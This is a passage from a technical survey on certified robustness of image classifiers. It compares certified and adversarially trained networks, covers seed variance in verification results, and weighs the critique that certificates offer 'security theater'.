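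Zhang and Frank measured this ratio for a smoothed model that predicts the angle of a rotated digit. The certificate guarantees that the prediction moves by at most 10 degrees, and PGD searched for a smaller ℓ2 change that moves it further. They tested 100 digits at a noise level of σ = 0.5. On 82 of them, the average certified radius was 0.146 and the average attack radius was 0.504. The ratio had a mean of 3.41 and a median of 3.48.

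On the other 18 digits, the search reached its limit of 5.0 without success, and Zhang and Frank left them out. If these digits have no adversarial examples within that limit, their ratios must be much larger than 3.4. If their certified radii were also about 0.146, each ratio would be at least 34, and the average over all 100 digits would be at least 9, though the median would hardly change. But the attack may have missed adversarial examples within the limit, in which case the ratios are unknown.

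For two digits the ratio was below 1, with a low of 0.39, so the attack succeeded inside the certified radius. This cannot happen if the certificate is correct. Zhang and Frank attribute these cases to estimating the model's variance and slope from a limited sample, and note that their 95% confidence intervals can fail 5% of the time. The intervals also rely on an approximation that holds only for large samples. Attacking certified inputs is therefore a useful check on probabilistic certificates.

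### Possible explanations

Loose proofs are the most likely reason adversarially trained networks receive almost no certificates. Ordinary attacks came very close to the exact answer in Marro and Lombardi's tests on small image networks and in Abad Rocamora and colleagues' tests of single text edits. Neither experiment covers large image networks, where nobody can compute the exact answer.

For networks with certified training, loose bounds directly explain at most 1.35 points of the gap at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, which is CC-Dist's entire gap. They have a larger indirect effect, because training must favour networks whose bounds are tight. De Palma varied how strongly CC-Dist imitates its adversarially trained teacher. At 2/255, stronger imitation steadily raised ordinary and attacked accuracy, but certified accuracy rose and then fell as the network became too hard to verify. Certified accuracy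 peaked at weaker imitation when the verifier used only interval bounds or CROWN than when it used branch and bound. A stronger verifier can therefore make it worthwhile to train a less constrained network.

The constraint itself mostly lowers accuracy on unaltered images. At 8/255, one CC-Dist network scored 55.13% on these images and its teacher 78.16%, a difference of 23 points, but under attack the difference was only 4.8 points. CC-Dist kept 67% of its correct answers under attack, and the teacher kept 53%. Certified training seems to have produced a network that classifies fewer images correctly but is more reliable on those it gets right. At 2/255 the differences were smaller, at 6.7 points on unaltered images and 2.6 under attack.

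A gentler constraint, such as IBP-R, isn't always better. IBP-R adds a penalty to adversarial training that depends on the area of the triangles in the linear relaxation. A neuron whose input ranges from l < 0 to u > 0 has a triangle of area −lu/2, so the penalty encourages ranges that barely cross zero. IBP-R works at 2/255 but did so much worse at 8/255 that De Palma left it out of the distillation experiments at that radius. SortNet's higher certified accuracy at 8/255 suggests that changing the architecture can help more than adjusting the training loss.

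More training data raises both certified and attacked accuracy. On RobustBench, one entry from *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (2024) uses 20 million generated images and reaches an attacked accuracy of 67.73%. Another, a slightly deeper network with no generated images listed, reaches 57.09%. Generated images also raised BRONet's certified accuracy, as described earlier. A shortage of data therefore helps explain why De Palma's certified networks are so far behind the RobustBench leader, but not why CC-Dist trails its teacher, since both trained on the same images.

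If attacks are weak, the leading models are less robust than they appear. Certified networks can be used to test this, because a proof limits how many errors an attack can have missed. AutoAttack missed errors on at most 0.4% of the test images for the 2020 network, and at most 1.35% for CC-Dist at 8/255. These networks might be unusually easy to attack, so the result may not hold for others.

Attacks have overestimated robustness by larger margins for networks with unusual components. MeanSparse's second RobustBench entry is built on a different network from the one discussed earlier. An attack that works around its zero gradients lowered its accuracy from 72.08% to 68.94%. The largest correction on the list is 11.1 points, for k-WTA. A new attack would have to lower the leading model's score by 38.7 points to reach CC-Dist's certified accuracy, making the model misclassify more than half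 of the images it still gets right. Nothing in the record of standard adversarially trained networks suggests that this is likely, but no proof rules it out.

### Differences between random seeds

A number called the seed determines a network's random initial weights and the random order of its training images. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, report that changing the seed alone can shift certified robustness by more than most published improvements do.

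They trained ten small four-layer residual networks on MNIST, stopping each when it reached 99.4% test accuracy. They trained ten more to detect frost in photographs of the Martian surface, reduced to 28×28 greyscale, and stopped at 84%. For each network, they used α,β-CROWN to try to certify the first 100 test images at several ℓ∞ radii, allowing five minutes per image.

| Dataset | ℓ∞ radius | Average share certified | Standard deviation across seeds |
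|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0005 | 67.5% | 4.9 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

Across seeds, the standard deviation of test accuracy was 0.06 points on MNIST and 0.2 points on the Mars images. But the share certified on MNIST differed by as much as 83 points between the best and worst seeds.

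Le and Cao surveyed eleven papers on certified robustness, none of which reported confidence intervals. The largest improvement in each paper ranged from 2.04 to 9.85 points. The 9.85-point improvement came from the paper behind the 2020 network in the RobustBench example, and LipNeXt's largest improvement was 8 points. Every improvement was smaller than the largest standard deviation on either dataset. A statistical test clearly confirmed this for MNIST. For the Mars images, the test gave enough evidence for ten of the eleven papers, but not for the one with the largest improvement.

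They also tested whether a seed that does well on some images also does well on others, by splitting the 100 images into two halves and comparing each network's score on both. The correlation between halves was at least 0.97 on MNIST, but as low as 0.31 on the Mars images. The low correlation on the Mars images may partly reflect the small sample of ten networks and 50 images per half.

This variation doesn't show that published improvements are mostly luck, because all twenty networks had ordinary training, while the papers in the survey mainly concern networks designed or trained for certification. De Palma trained CC-Dist six times for each CIFAR-10 radius. The 95% confidence interval for average certified accuracy was ±0.24 points at 2/255 and ±0.50 points at 8/255. These intervals imply standard deviations of about half a point or less, compared with 28.9 points in the worst case on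 MNIST.

The choice of radius explains part of this contrast. On MNIST, the average share certified fell by 59 points as the radius rose from 0.006 to 0.008. At that rate, shifting a network's certified radii by 0.001, roughly a quarter of a brightness step, changes its score by about 30 points. Le and Cao also count only completed proofs, so the differences may reflect how easy each network is to verify rather than how robust it is.

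Their advice to report confidence intervals still matters for certified training, where many recent gains are small. At 2/255, CC-Dist leads the same method without a teacher by 0.92 points, more than the uncertainty. At 8/255 it leads by 0.16 points, well within the uncertainty, and De Palma claims no improvement there.

### Whether certification gives security

Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". Their main point is that an input an attacker has already altered can have its own certificate, because a certificate for a new input guarantees that the answer is stable but not that it is correct.

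For example, the linear classifier with w = (3, 4) and b = −5 gives the point (3, 2) a score of 12 and a certified ℓ2 radius of 2.4. An attacker can lower the score by 20, to −8, with a change of length 4. The altered input then has the wrong label and a valid certificate of radius 1.6. Someone who sees only the altered input and its certificate has no sign of an attack. Cullen and colleagues conclude that only a missing certificate gives reliable, usable information. They accept that attacked inputs may tend to have smaller radii, because they often lie close to a decision boundary, but point out that no theorem guarantees this.

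Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help attackers. In the example, an attacker who knows the radius is 2.4 can skip every smaller change. They therefore recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. This protects against black-box attackers, but a white-box attacker can compute the radius by running the verifier.

Cullen and colleagues also object that real attackers may use rotations or a norm other than the certified one, and that current radii are often too small to exclude all invisible changes. A radius of 2 also means little to a user who doesn't know how far apart the classes are in the data. Users who hear the word "guarantee" may drop other precautions. To make certificates more useful in practice, Cullen and colleagues call for comparisons of running time and memory across smoothing, interval and Lipschitz methods, which VNN-COMP doesn't provide. They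 also want openly audited software, modeled on OpenDP, a shared library for differential privacy whose developers check both code and proofs. The errors that Tobler and colleagues found in GloRo's code support the case for such audits.

The usual argument for certification is that only a proof remains valid as new attacks appear. Hu and colleagues use this argument to motivate LipNeXt, noting that a model judged robust by current tests may fail against a more sophisticated attack later. Cullen and colleagues agree that a certificate holds for any attack within its stated limits. The many broken defences described earlier support this argument. No new attack can reduce the 2020 network's certified accuracy of 32.24% unless someone finds an error in the proof or the software.

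The two positions are compatible, because a certificate is durable only for the perturbation set it names. Cullen and colleagues also accept that a partial improvement in security is still an improvement. Their stronger claim, that certificates may reduce security by creating false confidence, depends on how users behave, and they support it with research on how people respond to privacy guarantees, not studies of people who rely on robustness certificates.

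The choice between the two kinds of model also depends on how often attacks occur. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, replacing the RobustBench leader with CC-Dist would lower accuracy on ordinary images from 93.68% to about 55%, in exchange for a guarantee on 35% of images. If every input were attacked, CC-Dist would be better only if the leader's true robust accuracy were less than about half of its attacked accuracy. Even if it were that low, the leader would still be better when attacks were rare, because CC-Dist would misclassify many more ordinary images.
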